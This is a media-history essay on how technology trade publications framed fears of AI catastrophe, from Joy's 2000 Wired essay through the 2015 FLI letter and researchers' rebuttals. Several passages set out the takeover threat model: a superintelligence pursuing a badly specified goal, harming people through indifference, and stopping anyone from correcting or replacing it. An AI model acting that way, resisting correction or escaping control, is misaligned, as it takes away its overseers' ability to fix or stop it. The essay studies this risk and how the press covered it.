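# How the technology trade press framed fears of AI catastrophe, 2014 to 2023

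## The technology trade press and the fear of AI catastrophe before 2014

The technology trade press consists of the publications and blogs that cover the technology industry for people who work in it, invest in it or follow it closely. In 2014 these outlets mostly treated the fear that advanced AI could escape human control and cause mass deaths or human extinction as celebrity news, reporting it as the opinion of a famous physicist or entrepreneur. By 2023 it had become one of their main subjects. New AI systems, warnings by prominent people and the commercial interests of publishers and their sources could each explain the change, but their effects are hard to separate because all three grew over the same years.

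The technology trade press had covered fears of AI catastrophe before 2014. Wired published a long essay on the subject in 2000, and by the end of 2012 editors already had a stock illustration for it, a picture from the Terminator films, in which a military computer called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity.

### Outlets and articles

IT trade titles such as Computerworld, ZDNet and The Register write for the people who buy and run computer systems at work. Startup blogs, chiefly TechCrunch and VentureBeat, write for founders and investors and regularly cover funding rounds. Consumer technology sites (The Verge, Engadget, Gizmodo) review phones and laptops for enthusiasts. Ars Technica falls between the IT titles and the consumer sites. The magazines Wired, IEEE Spectrum and MIT Technology Review run longer pieces.

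Several of these are borderline. On a strict definition, only the IT titles, the startup blogs and IEEE Spectrum, the member magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, are trade publications. Wired and MIT Technology Review have many readers with no job in technology, and the consumer sites write for shoppers. The argument for including them is that people in the industry read them and pitch stories to them, and that they work from the same announcements as the narrower titles. General news organisations such as the BBC, and popular-science magazines such as New Scientist, fall outside even the broader definition and are useful mainly for comparison.

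The Register writes nearly everything in a mock-tabloid voice and routinely calls scientists "boffins", so a robot joke there is weaker evidence of contempt for the subject than the same joke in Computerworld.

An article's format shows whose opinion it carries. A news item reports one event, often straight from a press release. A trend piece claims to describe a wider movement, sometimes from only three or four examples. A contributed opinion post comes from an outsider, frequently an executive or researcher with a stake in the matter. Most outlets depend on advertising, events or subscriptions, so free copy appeals to them. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) was a contributed piece, written for Wired while Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. One of the replies was also contributed, by Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership, to the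 trade title HPCwire. On a company blog, a firm writes about itself without an outside editor, though journalists quote such posts heavily. Someone who reports that "TechCrunch thinks AI is dangerous" may be relying only on a founder's guest post.

### The catastrophe worry, step by step

The argument starts from superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, require it to greatly surpass people in emotional and practical matters as well as cognitive ones. The usual route to such a system is self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. The University of Cambridge repeated Good's argument in November 2012,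 when it announced a proposed Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (existential risks are those that threaten human extinction). The founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price and Tallinn added a reason to think such a machine is possible, which is that biology has already produced thinking matter small enough to fit in a skull, and computers don't have that size limit.

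The next step in the argument is that a machine pursues whatever goals its makers built into it, which may not be what they meant or what other people want. It could therefore harm people without malice. Price compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, which are dying out because people reshape the environment to suit themselves, not because people are hostile to them. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* quoted his warning about "machines whose interests don't include us".

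Techdirt's *Cambridge Proposes New Centre To Study Ways Technology May Make Humans Extinct* (2012), an opinion post on a technology-policy blog, made the sceptics' best argument. It objected that the researchers took it for granted that an intelligent machine would share the human drive for dominance, expansion or procreation. The gorilla comparison answers half of this objection, since it doesn't require the machine to be hostile. It still assumes that the machine has a goal on a scale large enough to crowd people out. Defenders of the worry reply that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy, material and computing power, so a machine could come to expand without starting with a drive to do so. Whether that reply works is one of the central disagreements in the subject, and news items of a few hundred words rarely got that far.

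The last step is loss of control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it the "control problem" in 2014, meaning the difficulty of governing what a superintelligence would do. In the dramatic version, the system outwits whoever tries to switch it off. There is also a slow version, which Joy presented in Wired in 2000 by quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. People hand one decision after another to machines because the machines decide better, until society is so complex and so dependent on them that turning them off "would amount to suicide". The slow version needs no hostile machine, and hardly needs one with goals, so it is very hard to illustrate with a picture of a robot.

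Headlines often combine the fear of AI catastrophe with four other concerns: autonomous weapons, job loss, biased software (such as a recruitment program that marks down women) and surveillance. Autonomous weapons pick their own targets, but the harm they do is usually harm that their owners intended. The other three also do harm while people remain in charge, and with systems far short of superintelligence. In an essay for a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, Rahtz treated unemployment, the long-term risks of AI and lethal autonomous weapons as three separate concerns. Headline writers had less reason to separate them, because "killer robots" can describe either armed drones or machines that wipe out humanity. In a jokey round-up for Skynet's birthday, Gizmodo linked to its own report on a British Ministry of Defence study of armed drones, with the warning that they risked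 "a Terminator-like reality". The study was about weapons that armies already used, but the round-up presented it as a story about machines taking over.

### Framing and the five stances

Framing means making some aspects of a subject prominent so that readers see it in a certain way. Researchers mostly take the idea from the political communication scholar Robert Entman. In his 1993 definition, quoted by Graves-Sandriman (2026) in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, a writer frames a subject by picking out parts of "a perceived reality" and making them "more salient" in a text that defines a problem, names its cause, passes moral judgement or recommends a remedy. Some scholars find this definition too loose to be useful, since every article selects something. Graves-Sandriman responds with four tests from earlier work: a frame must have identifiable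 features of language or concept, be commonly used by journalists, be distinguishable from other frames, and be recognisable to people other than the researcher. The Terminator frame easily passes all four. It also shows that headlines, pictures, placement and the choice of quotations frame a story as well as wording does.

Stance is a narrower concept: it is how an article treats the fear of AI catastrophe. Most of the coverage falls into five stances. The headlines below are invented, and all report the same imaginary event, a computing professor's warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

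| Stance | What the writer does | Invented headline |
|---|---|---|
| Mockery | Treats the worry as a joke | Hide your toaster: professor says Skynet is coming |
| Dismissal | Argues that the worry is mistaken or too distant to matter | Why superintelligent machines are not worth losing sleep over |
| Relay | Reports the warning without judging it | AI could wipe out humanity, professor warns |
| Redirection | Argues that other harms of AI deserve the attention instead | Forget the apocalypse: biased software is refusing people loans today |
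| Adoption | Treats the worry as a serious possibility in the publication's own voice | The professor is right, and nobody has a plan |

A single article can take more than one stance. A writer can relay a warning faithfully under a headline that mocks it, so anyone counting stances across hundreds of articles needs a rule for such cases. Relaying a warning is not neutral either, because publishing it makes it prominent. Contributed posts are also hard to classify as adoption. Joy's essay in Wired was his own opinion, but the line beneath its title stated without attribution that the new technologies "are threatening to make humans an endangered species", and readers could fairly take that as the magazine's view.

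### From Joy's essay to "Terminator studies"

Joy traced his alarm to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil's record as an inventor led him to see them as a near-term possibility. Joy himself estimated that computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 would exist by 2030. He grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, arguing that all three can self-replicate. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, whereas one bot can become many. He also argued that a small group could use these technologies to cause mass destruction, because they require only knowledge, while a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large plants. For the odds of human extinction, he cited the philosopher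 John Leslie, who put the risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of survival.

This clearly counts as adoption, and by a man whose Unix software much of the industry used. The essay's argument about AI itself is thin, though. Joy went straight from computing power to human-level intelligence, while admitting that the software he knew showed no sign of thinking. He expected trouble mainly because he had seen engineers overestimate their own designs throughout his career. That is a good reason for caution about nearly any technology, and the essay's most concrete fears concern engineered plagues and runaway nanomachines. Karin noted in HPCwire that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz", and that Joy had repeated its argument on CNN and at events of the Aspen Institute, a policy forum. Joy also blamed commerce for the earlier silence, writing, "There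 is no profit in publicizing the dangers." By 2023, critics of the AI companies were arguing that there was.

Eight years later, in June 2008, IEEE Spectrum gave a whole issue to the singularity, the idea that machines of greater-than-human intelligence will bring change too fast and too strange to foresee. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) had launched the modern version of the idea and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Glenn Zorpette opened the issue with *Waiting for the Rapture*, which criticized the belief, Kurzweil's above all, that people then alive would upload their minds into computers and never die. He thought the timetable wildly optimistic and the neuroscience poor. He gave catastrophe one sentence, in which he credited "sci-fi writers" with the scenarios where humankind becomes prey.

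Yet Zorpette did not reject the premise. He called the brain a very powerful and very odd computer and reported that most mathematical philosophers think a machine could reproduce all its functions, given time. He also expected computers to become "stupendously powerful". These views might well raise the question of what such machines would do, but the opening essay skipped it to argue about eternal life. The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, called the singularity story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), an announcement of the issue, described a range of opinion from "fervent believers" to "extreme skeptics", which left out people who believed the forecast and were frightened by it. In dismissing the promise of the singularity, the issue also neglected the danger. Some other editors seem to have been less sceptical, since Zorpette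 complained about "respectful and essentially credulous articles in the science press".

The Cambridge announcement of November 2012 offers the first good chance to compare many outlets' coverage of one event. Cambridge listed biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change alongside AI, but headline writers focused on robots. The Register's headline was "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES", and ITPro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* referred to a "Terminator-style threat". SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) also used the word, but in quotation marks. The technology column *Robot wars* (net.wars, 2012) remarked that many threats were on the list and that everyone seemed to be focusing on one.

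The tone of the articles often differed from that of their headlines. TechRadar's *Super brains to guard against robot apocalypse* took its subheadings from the dialogue of the film *2001*, in which the computer HAL turns murderous, and assured readers that "this isn't a joke". It then gave Price's reasoning fairly, including his point that a danger can deserve preparation even if it sounds unlikely. TNW's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) went from "believe it or not" to "Better safe than sorry, we suppose" in a few paragraphs. This mixture probably arose partly because writers added jokes to articles that took much of their substance from Cambridge's press release. TechRadar, Techdirt and The Register all reproduced the release's opening phrase, "a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer".

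SlashGear's *New AI think-tank hopes to get real on Existential Risk*, on a gadget site, came closest to reporting the story without comment. Dice's *Cambridge University vs. Skynet*, on a careers site for technology workers, argued that the worry was far-fetched when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could barely find film times. Techdirt did not mock the centre and thought the subject worth studying, but asked the researchers to keep to "the most likely scenarios". No outlet in the group said in its own voice that the danger was real.

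On the forum LessWrong, where many users already took the worry seriously, a commenter on *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) made a rough count of Terminator references in 16 of the news stories about the centre. Eight had a picture from the films and 11 mentioned them in the text. Only New Scientist's story had neither a Terminator picture nor a reference to HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger. That story, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), listed robots "that escape our control" alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. The sample was small, as Google News listed 119 sources at the time, and it mixed general newspapers with technology sites, so it cannot show that the trade press treated the subject less seriously than other outlets did. General news outlets also made the Terminator comparison.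 Nerlich (2023), who surveyed British newspapers in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, recalled that some tabloids called the centre the centre for "Terminator studies". The BBC illustrated its report with the Terminator robot.

A writer on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog tried to explain the pattern at the time. In the writer's account, the story gets attention because of the contrast between old Cambridge and the wild threats it is studying. Illustrators use a familiar image, even when the researchers have said that the real threat is of another kind. Outlets then copy one another, and journalists form their idea of the subject from the resulting pictures. The writer proposed that readers apply a "silliness heuristic", judging a message by its surface and discarding it if it resembles something silly or low in status. No experiment supports this essayist's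 explanation, but it fits the copying visible in the 2012 stories. It also fits Price's remark in the Cambridge announcement that leaving such risks outside "serious" investigation for sociological reasons was an additional danger.

Some coverage was serious despite the jokes. In June 2013 Slashdot, a site where programmers share and discuss links, posted a summary of a feature about Tallinn and the research centres at Oxford and Cambridge. A reader replied that any machine, however smart, must find energy and obey the laws of nature, and that the rest was fear mongering. The site's moderators marked the comment "Insightful" and gave it five points, the highest score.

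## 2014 to January 2015: the warnings of Hawking and Musk as technology news

In 2014 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk took up the same warning as the philosopher, the astrophysicist and the software engineer behind the Cambridge centre, whom few readers of gadget sites could have named. Hawking was probably the best-known scientist alive. Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and technology sites would write up a single post of his on Twitter. Between May 2014 and January 2015 both men spoke repeatedly about AI and catastrophe, and the trade press mostly ran their remarks as news about Hawking and Musk themselves.

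### A film, a book and a tweet

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published an article by Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. According to Nerlich, the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about machine intelligence, inspired the piece. The four opened with the film and called dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction "potentially our worst mistake in history". In *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI*, Payne (2014) reposted the opening lines on the robotics site Robohub, including the mention of the film, without comment. In *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, an October story for the internet-culture site The Daily Dot, Klee recalled an essay on "the double-edged nature of artificial intelligence" that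 had started arguments about whether robots would enslave people.

Musk also brought up the films in his own warning, to make a point about foresight. In a passage that Quartz's *Elon Musk is spending $10 million to save us from an evil robot takeover* reprinted in January 2015, he pointed out that the people who built the AI in *Terminator* had not expected the result, and he compared the surprise to Monty Python's Spanish Inquisition.

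Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published that summer, used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine reaches the goal its makers set in a way they never intended. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* retold his example, in which programmers tell a superintelligence to make people happy and it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom argued that the machine could do this even if it knew that nobody wanted it, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind. He also expected people to get only one attempt, since a superintelligence with the wrong goal would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

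The book became technology news on the first weekend of August, when Musk recommended it in a tweet that described AI as "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. The Christian Science Monitor counted thousands of retweets and favourites.

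Headlines soon dropped the word "potentially" from Musk's warning. Digital Trends' *Artificial Intelligence could be 'worse than nukes,' Tesla CEO Elon Musk says* put quotation marks around "worse than nukes," a phrase Musk had not written. The Independent's *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'* also omitted the word from its headline, though the article kept it. By October, Strange (2014) wrote in *We are 'summoning the demon' with AI*, a story for the technology and culture site Mashable, that Musk had called AI as dangerous as nuclear war.

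The coverage gave Musk more space than Bostrom's argument. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, changed "AI" to "robots" in the headline and introduced Musk as a man people compare to the comic-book hero Tony Stark, now worried about "a new villain". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence 'Potentially More Dangerous Than Nukes'* said Bostrom's book "involves a robot uprising". In Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* (2014), Musk's tweet about AI followed one from the same Saturday in which he praised the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*. On a forum for electronics hobbyists, Czapala (2014), in *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all*, linked to an article about the book on the news site Vox. Bostrom's own view was less absolute than that title. He wrote in his preface that people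 could in principle build a superintelligence that protected human values, but that doing so would be difficult.

Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2014) did better. Its writer told readers that Musk did not seem to be exaggerating, described Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and quoted Bostrom's answer that people should be scared of new technology, "but scared about the right things".

### The demon and the end of the human race

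In early October, Musk told a Vanity Fair conference that a machine given the job of getting rid of spam might conclude that the best way to do so was to get rid of people. This is another example of perverse instantiation, and it is closer to the book than either of his tweets. Geier's (2014) story for the business magazine Fortune, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, nevertheless began with the computer HAL 9000 and Cyberdyne Systems, the company that builds Skynet.

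Musk made his best-known remark about AI on 24 October at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, late in a question session that had also covered topics like mining the moon. When an audience member asked about AI, he said it was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He then said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and that in the stories the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon.

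Several outlets reported Musk's whole answer. Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, included both the call for regulation and the demon remark, as did the summary in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"*, which drew 583 comments. Vice's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is an 'Existential Threat' to Humanity* mentioned the demon in the article but not in the headline.

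Other outlets joked about Musk's comparison of AI to a demon. HotHardware, a site for people who build their own computers, asked in *Could It Be SATAN?!* whether Musk, whom many consider a genius, was "just trying to rile people up". In The Daily Dot, Klee suggested that Musk was getting into the Halloween spirit, and the subheading proposed that if AI was a demon, apps must be vampires. Trusted Reviews' *Elon Musk says building AI is like 'summoning the demon'* referred to his fear of "clever-clogs computing". Even Adhikari's (2014) story about regulation, written for a network of technology business sites, ran under the title *Elon Musk Calls for Preventive AI Demon Wrangling*. One reader there dismissed most existing AI as "glorified chat bots".

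Hawking's warning in December fared better. The BBC was interviewing him about the new communication system Intel had built for him, which uses a basic form of AI, and asked him about improvements in the technology. He replied that primitive AI had proved very useful, but that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

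Hawking's two sentences summarize Good's intelligence explosion, so any outlet that copied them also printed a reason for the fear. Musk's remark about a demon included no such reason. Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014) and CIO's *Stephen Hawking says AI could 'end human race'* relayed the reasoning, and CIO, a magazine for managers of company computer systems, added that Hawking saw no threat in the AI of the day. *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), from the news agency AFP, also carried the argument but added a comparison with the Terminator films that Hawking had not made. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also included a passage on his robotic voice, which he refused to replace because it had become "my trademark".

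The NESS's *The Future Threat of AI* (2014), a post by a sceptical blogger, attributed the latest wave of stories to the fame of Hawking and Musk and predicted "a media distraction for a day or two".

### The letter of January 2015, and what became of it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaign and grant-making body that Tallinn, Tegmark and three others set up in 2014, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico for a conference from 2 to 5 January 2015. On 11 January it published an open letter.

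The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a four-paragraph letter. The signatories devote half of it to progress. They write that AI has had successes in speech recognition, translation and other tasks, and that small improvements are now worth large sums of money. They also raise the possibility of ending disease and poverty. They then recommend research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The most negative words are "potential pitfalls", in a sentence that also mentions benefits. The letter does not contain the words robot, danger, safety, extinction or superintelligence.

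Writers who sensed a fear of catastrophe behind the letter had grounds for doing so, however. The research document attached to it has a section on keeping control of systems that surpass people at most mental tasks, and Bostrom was among the signatories. Many researchers with more ordinary interests also signed. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from CSER in Cambridge, reported over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as signatories on the first day, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the version printed in AI Magazine, had nearly 7,000 names. Russell comes first on FLI's list of prominent signatories, ahead of the heads of AI associations and the founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014. Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th.

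The mildest headline was CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), on the science site Phys.org, was nearly as restrained, but it carried a picture of a humanoid robot called Roboy. *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, from Gizmodo's science and futurism section io9, explained that nobody was asking for a ban on AI research, and its writer disclosed having signed the letter. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* had a subheading about "society-friendly robots". TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* (2015) also reported the institute's concern with inequality and unemployment, which most of the others left out.

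Two technology sites also reported the letter's recommendation as a promise. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* for CNET, wrote that the letter "pledges" to keep AI from growing beyond humanity's control, but it contains no such pledge. On the same day, Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (2015) described the signatories as "promising" that AI would not end humanity. The text ran below a picture of the Terminator.

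On 15 January, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants. According to CSER (2015), most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI's headline was that Musk had donated the money "to keep AI beneficial", and Siegel (2015) republished it on Robohub in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Other sites focused on the harm AI might do.

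Engadget and HotHardware both mentioned Skynet in their headlines about Elon Musk's $10 million donation to AI research, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015) and *Elon Musk Donates $10 Million To AI Research, Hopes To Prevent Skynet*. Wired's headline had AI "turning evil". The most extreme headlines came from socalTECH, a regional business site, which ran *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015), and Jalopnik, a car blog, which ran *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015). Silicon UK's headline, *Elon Musk Donates $10m To Protect Humanity From AI Threat*, was straightforward, but the line below it was about extinction "at the mechanical hands of robotic gentry".

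| Outlet and key words | Stance of headline | What the headline added or lost |
|---|---|---|
| **The letter** | | |
| CIO, "sensibly" | Relay | Made the whole industry the author |
| *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* | Relay | Added "safety"; lost the benefits |
| Gizmodo, "Letter of Warning" | Relay | Turned a research agenda into a warning |
| ITPro, "against AI 'pitfalls'" | Relay | Kept one word of a sentence about benefits; made Hawking the main signatory |
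| TechCentral.ie, "perils" | Relay | Raised "pitfalls" to "perils" |
| Statt, "Protect Mankind From Machines" | Relay | Added an enemy; lost the research |
| Silicon Republic, "deal" | Relay | Added a contract and the end of humanity |
| **The gift** | | |
| Siegel, "beneficial" | Relay | Nothing |
| Silicon UK, "Protect Humanity" | Relay | Added a threat to everyone; lost the grants |
| Engadget, "full Skynet" | Mockery | Replaced a research aim with a film plot |
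| HotHardware, "Prevent Skynet" | Mockery | Kept the research; added the film |
| Wired, "turning evil" | Mockery, mild | Added a motive |
| Quartz, "evil robot takeover" | Mockery | Added a motive, bodies and a rebellion |
| socalTECH, "Killer Robot Armies" | Mockery | Mixed up superintelligence and weapons |
| Jalopnik, "Murdering You" | Mockery | Added murder; lost the research |

All seven headlines on the letter relay a warning, and six of the eight on the gift make a joke. The difference may come from the choice of outlets, because no outlet appears in both halves of the table, and gadget and car sites joke more than IT magazines whatever the subject. Journalists may also have found a thousand scientists harder to joke about than one billionaire's gift. The headlines on the letter also distorted it. Readers would have learned less about the letter from Silicon Republic's headline alone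 than from CIO's, although both headlines have the same stance.

### How the jokes worked

A Terminator reference changes the cause of the disaster. Skynet turns on its makers, whereas Bostrom's machine keeps pursuing the goal they gave it. A reader told that AI might "turn evil" naturally asks whether a computer could be evil, and may sensibly answer no. A contributor to OSNews (2014), a site about operating systems, did so after Musk's demon remark. The contributor, who had worked on AI twenty years earlier, argued that only something sentient could be evil, that nobody would ever create a truly sentient machine, and that any other problem would come down to "software bugs, not evilness". This argument works against the film, but Bostrom could accept nearly all of it, since a badly specified goal is itself a kind of software bug. His worry is that a superintelligence would not let anyone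 fix it.

Pictures had a similar effect. eTeknix's *Elon Musk – Artificial Intelligence is Akin to 'Summoning the Demon'* used an image from *Terminator 2*. HotHardware showed Musk staring at a robot in a Tesla factory, although the warnings were about software. Software is hard to photograph, so editors used pictures of robots even when the headline was sober.

The jokes rarely extended beyond the headline. Below its Skynet line, Engadget's article fairly summarized the aim, which was to make sure that computers still listen to people once they surpass human intelligence. Jalopnik quoted FLI's announcement at length, and socalTECH told its readers about "safe and ethical use". As in 2012, writers took the substance from a press release and added the jokes themselves. Joking let them cover a strange claim without seeming to believe it, and took no reporting time.

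A joke could also be repeated as fact. *Anti-Skynet*, a report by the local broadcaster NBC Bay Area, said FLI's mission was "to keep computers from going evil, according to Wired". *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a news story on the Oxford Martin School's website, still used the word "evil" in the summer, when FLI awarded the grants. The 37 projects included a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", which concerns what armies do rather than whether computers turn evil.

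Writers used the speakers' fame as a reason to listen as often as they used it for comedy. Vaas (2014) listed Musk's high-speed transport scheme, his solar company and his spending on Mars before the tweet, and concluded that people would pay attention. The Christian Science Monitor argued in August that such a comment would be easy to dismiss if it came from someone less prominent. Trusted Reviews called Musk "the real-life Tony Stark", which is both praise and a joke. Fame has no bearing on whether the warning was right. Musk's rockets are some evidence of his judgement in engineering, but hardly any of his judgement about the goals of a superintelligence, on which Russell had far better credentials. Russell had signed both the May article and the January letter, but none of the headlines above names him.

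Musk joked about the subject too. On the day of the gift he tweeted that AI safety is "all fun & games until someone loses an I". Jalopnik's writer ended with the tweet, conceding that Musk had made the closing joke first.

A few publications discussed the argument behind the warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's January article used the phrase "robot uprising", but it also explained the control problem in Bostrom's own words and asked how anyone could predict the behaviour of a more intelligent machine. Fortune (2015), reporting the first $7 million of grants in July, told readers that the disasters in question were not "the typical Hollywood fare". In the trade press, the clearest exception was MIT Technology Review, which early in 2015 ran a long essay on Bostrom's book by the writer and programmer Paul Ford. Ford engaged with the book's argument and considered both whether a true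 AI is possible and whether it would be dangerous. By the time his essay appeared, about six months after Musk's tweet, AI researchers had begun to answer the warnings in public.

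## Late 2014 to 2016: AI researchers and companies answer the warnings

Rodney Brooks answered the warnings on his company's blog in November 2014, within three weeks of Musk's remark about summoning the demon. Brooks had founded Rethink Robotics, which built the factory robot Baxter, and his previous company, iRobot, made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Over the next two years, other researchers and a Washington think tank joined him. They argued that superintelligence was too distant to matter, that nobody knew a path to it, that the people raising the alarm did not understand the field, and that the alarm could lead to cuts in AI research funding. Journalists could now quote AI builders to counter Hawking and Musk, though several of these builders worked for companies that sold AI.

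### Brooks and the Roomba

Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) reprints Brooks's post. He told readers to "relax" and "chill", because in his view people had mistaken progress in one part of AI for progress in the whole. Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent advances, trains layered networks of simple units on large numbers of examples. A machine trained this way can tell whether a picture contains a cat, but Brooks argued that it has little idea what a cat is or that cats are more like dogs than salamanders, and that it has no goals of its own.

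Brooks did not expect faster computers to close the gap. People had built winged aircraft for more than a century before researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got one to land on a branch, as birds do, by working out the mathematics of stalling. He thought a malevolent AI would require much harder advances, which would most likely take centuries.

His best illustration was his own Roomba, which circles a spot when it senses dirt until the dirt is gone, but doesn't know that houses or people exist. It treats a person in its way like any other obstacle.

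The Roomba is a good argument against the idea of an "intentionally evil" machine, which Brooks set out to refute. It is less reassuring about Bostrom's machine, which harms people because it is indifferent to them. The Roomba is already indifferent, and is harmless because it can't do much. A month later, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) made a similar point, warning that a machine might kill everyone as a side effect, not that it would "wake up" and want to. Brooks had a partial answer, that a machine has to understand people deeply to outwit them. On that view indifference alone is not dangerous, and the question is how far away such understanding is.

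Brooks cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had done no better than non-experts, and the predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the forecasts were made. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". If so, his own estimate of "centuries" was also a guess. The analysis also weakens his complaint that the worriers were "in tech but not AI", since people in AI had no better record at predicting dates.

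Motherboard, Vice's technology site, raised none of this. Its writer called the post an "excellent case" and an "internet suplex", after the wrestling throw, and joked that Baxter's only function was to put people out of work.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted argument of the period in an interview published by the news site Fusion in February 2015, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*. Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, said he had no more reason to work on evil AI than on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might be overcrowded and polluted in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about it now.

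Ng also said that he saw no "realistic path" from the software of the day to software that turns evil. As evidence, he said that English-to-Chinese translation systems had processed far more translated text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that the brain learns by a very different method, which AI researchers had yet to find. When the interviewer asked whether sentient AI might exist in 40 years, Ng talked about algorithms, and the interviewer told readers that he had not answered the question. The headline mentioned "killer robots", but all of Ng's quoted remarks about AI turning evil concerned software.

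By the next year Ng had picked up the phrase. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), a Fortune report from a conference on 9 March, quoted him comparing worry about killer robots with worry about overpopulation on Mars. He said he didn't object to committees that studied the question, "but I don't want to be on it". He was more concerned that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years, and he suggested that governments pay people to study. Ng had dismissed one fear and raised another in the same speech, and the headline used the one about jobs. In a Quora answer that HuffPost republished, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

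The comparison to overpopulation on Mars assumes part of what is in dispute. A Mars colony would fill up gradually, and colonists who noticed the crowding could still do something about it. Bostrom expected people to get only one attempt at a superintelligence, so in his view they have to solve the problem before one appears.

The claim that early work would be unproductive is harder to answer. If nobody knows how an intelligent machine will be built, research on controlling it could easily address the wrong kind of machine. The World Economic Forum writers replied that making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, and they compared the task with managing climate change. They also expected human-level machines later than AI scientists did, so their case for starting early did not depend on an early arrival. But in 2015 there was very little completed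 research to show whether early work was productive.

### Who counted as an expert

Brooks had complained that the famous people worried about AI were outsiders, and Ng's interviewer wrote that Musk and Hawking were not closely familiar with current AI. In response to a warning from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, TechCrunch's first-person opinion post *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused him, Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates of "poisoning the well" over something they did not understand.

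Popular Science, a general magazine outside the trade press, blamed journalists as well. Its article *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked the coverage of that January's FLI letter. The writer pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted any of the researchers behind the letter, and accused reporters of "lying to you". The complaint about the reporting was fair. The writer interviewed Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had worked on the letter, and he said that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us".

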